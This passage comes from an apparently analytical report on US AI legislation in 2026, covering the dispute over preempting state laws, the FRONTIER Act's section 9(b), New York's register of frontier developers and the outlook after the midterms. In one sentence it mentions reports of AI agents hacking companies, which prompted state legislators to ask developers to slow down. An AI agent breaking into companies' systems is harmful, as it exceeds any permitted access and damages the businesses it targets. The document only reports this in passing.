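| June 2026 | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, discussion draft | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | The sponsors split up the draft |
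| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) | No "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas | In committee |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Only less protective laws give way | Summary published, but not the full text |

The details come from two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and those about the June draft come from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

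The 2025 vote showed that the Senate would not block state AI regulation without replacing it. Cruz's objection in 2026 showed that he would not accept federal rules that left state laws intact. To overcome both obstacles, a bill had to combine federal duties with some preemption of state laws, which gave each side a reason to think it was conceding too much.

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act was one attempt at such a bargain. It would limit state rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas in which the act would create federal duties. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy. The section is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but within those three areas it would work mostly as a ceiling, because states could not require more of developers than Congress did. Trahan's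 revision would set a floor that states could exceed.

The difference would matter to Larkspur after a serious incident, which it would have to report within 72 hours under the federal deadline. If one state passed a law requiring a report within 24 hours and another passed one allowing 15 days, section 9(b) would prevent both states from enforcing their new rules, and Larkspur would have to meet only the federal deadline. Under the floor, the first state could enforce its 24-hour rule, but the federal deadline would override the 15-day rule.

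A third state might set a stricter deadline than the federal law, requiring reports within 24 hours, but cover fewer incidents, only those in which somebody dies. A court could compare the deadlines and the covered incidents separately or compare the two laws as a whole, and a company operating in 50 states might wait years for a ruling. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating which method courts should use, or by having an official publish a list of the state laws that remain in force.

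Industry groups wanted a single set of rules nationwide. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The association also counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, of which 131 became law. The 131 laws are a better measure of what companies have to comply with, though they include many kinds of AI law besides those for frontier models.

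The companies' demands varied, however. By June OpenAI was urging Congress to build on existing state laws, including a fairly strong one in Illinois that Anthropic also supported. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that companies were growing impatient because states were moving ahead of Congress.

State legislators were the most organized opponents of preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter on June 16 opposing the three-year freeze, which they warned the industry would use in court to strike down state measures. The signers included Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Utah. Preemption also divided people who otherwise wanted the same federal rules. ArcaMax reported that Trahan had faced significant pushback over it even before she published the draft.

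Trahan's change in November addressed that criticism but probably made the bill less attractive to Republicans. The sponsors had cited uniform national standards as a selling point in their summary, and Obernolte had not yet agreed to her revision. A federal floor would still help companies by setting one national minimum, but they would also have to comply with any stricter state laws.

Preemption best explains the stalemate of 2026, because it accounts for Cruz's conduct, Trahan's difficulties and the White House's support for one kind of statute. It doesn't explain 2023 and 2024 nearly as well, because the licensing frameworks stalled before the moratorium made state law the central dispute. Paul's reported objection to Kennedy's bill concerned its breadth, not the states.

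### New York's register

New York has already created a register of AI developers, so the failure of the federal proposals does not show that one is politically impossible. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. As amended in early 2026, the act requires large frontier developers to register with the state. Registration was due to start in November 2026, ahead of the law's general effective date of January 1, 2027.

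Such a law is easier to pass in New York than in Congress. Democrats controlled both houses of the legislature and the governorship, and a bill there doesn't need a 60 percent majority to end debate. The register was also one part of a larger safety law, so its passage isn't evidence that legislators wanted a register for its own sake. But it does show that a bill containing a register can become law, even when the White House is hostile and the companies can spend heavily on lobbying.

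Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, failed even though Broadband Breakfast's account of it mentions no register. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in that chamber. Two states are a small sample, but in both, party control and the White House's influence seem to have mattered much more than registration did.

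Fiefia's voters did not seem to mind his bill. In June he won 69.5 percent of the vote in a primary against a sitting Republican state senator. Many factors affect primaries, so this is only modest evidence that Republicans can support such rules and still get elected.

In Congress, too, there is little sign that registration was the main obstacle. The FRONTIER Act, which includes a register, had gained 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. Cruz's reported reasons for blocking Warner's bill concerned who would hold power, the states, and China. None of these is a strong objection to a form that gives a company's name and owners. More likely, registration is too small a step to attract the effort needed to pass a law. Its supporters usually want audits or testing as well, so they attach the register to a larger bill, and it fails when that bill does. No member is known to have introduced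 a bill that would only register frontier developers, which would be the clearest test of whether registration itself is an obstacle.

New York's law also changes the argument for a federal register. Once the largest companies are filing with the state, a similar federal form would add little work for them. But opponents can argue that federal officials could consult New York's records instead. That would depend on New York's cooperation and might miss a developer that does too little business in the state for the law to apply.

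The sponsors of state AI laws did not consider those laws sufficient. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), legislators from New York, Illinois and California responded to reports of AI agents hacking companies by asking developers to slow down. One of them, Scott Wiener of California, won a seat in the House in November.

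### The position in early December 2026

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the midterm elections, according to Lau and colleagues' November roundup. From January, Cruz would no longer chair the Commerce Committee, and Republicans would no longer decide which bills reached the floor. But any single senator could still block a request for unanimous consent.

With 56 votes, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill. That looks possible, since Hawley, Kennedy and Jerry Moran had all sponsored AI safety bills and Thune had been negotiating one, but their bills differed greatly and none of the four was committed to a register. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if every member voted.

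Public concern might persuade some of them. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring, and voters approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers. But the poll combined AI and data centers in a single answer, so some of those voters may have been angry about electricity bills and had no opinion on whether OpenAI should register with the Commerce Department.

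Democrats also had to decide who would write a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who was set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus to help write and advance AI bills, but a caucus, unlike a committee, cannot hold a markup.

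Schatz had wanted the Senate to take up AI in the lame-duck session, but by early December neither chamber was known to have voted on a frontier-model bill during that session. The AI measure with the best chance was a restriction on chip exports to China, which members hoped to add to the annual defense bill. Johnson and Jeffries both supported the idea. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members can use it to pass other measures, but nobody is known to have proposed adding a register of developers to it.

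Waiting until January would strengthen the Democrats' bargaining position in Congress and weaken that of Republicans who wanted to limit state laws, but it would not change the president's. Trahan's floor would suit the new majorities, but Trump had asked for a national standard that would preempt stricter state laws, and he could veto a bill without one. Her party would then have to choose between giving up some state protections and trying to find the votes to override the veto.
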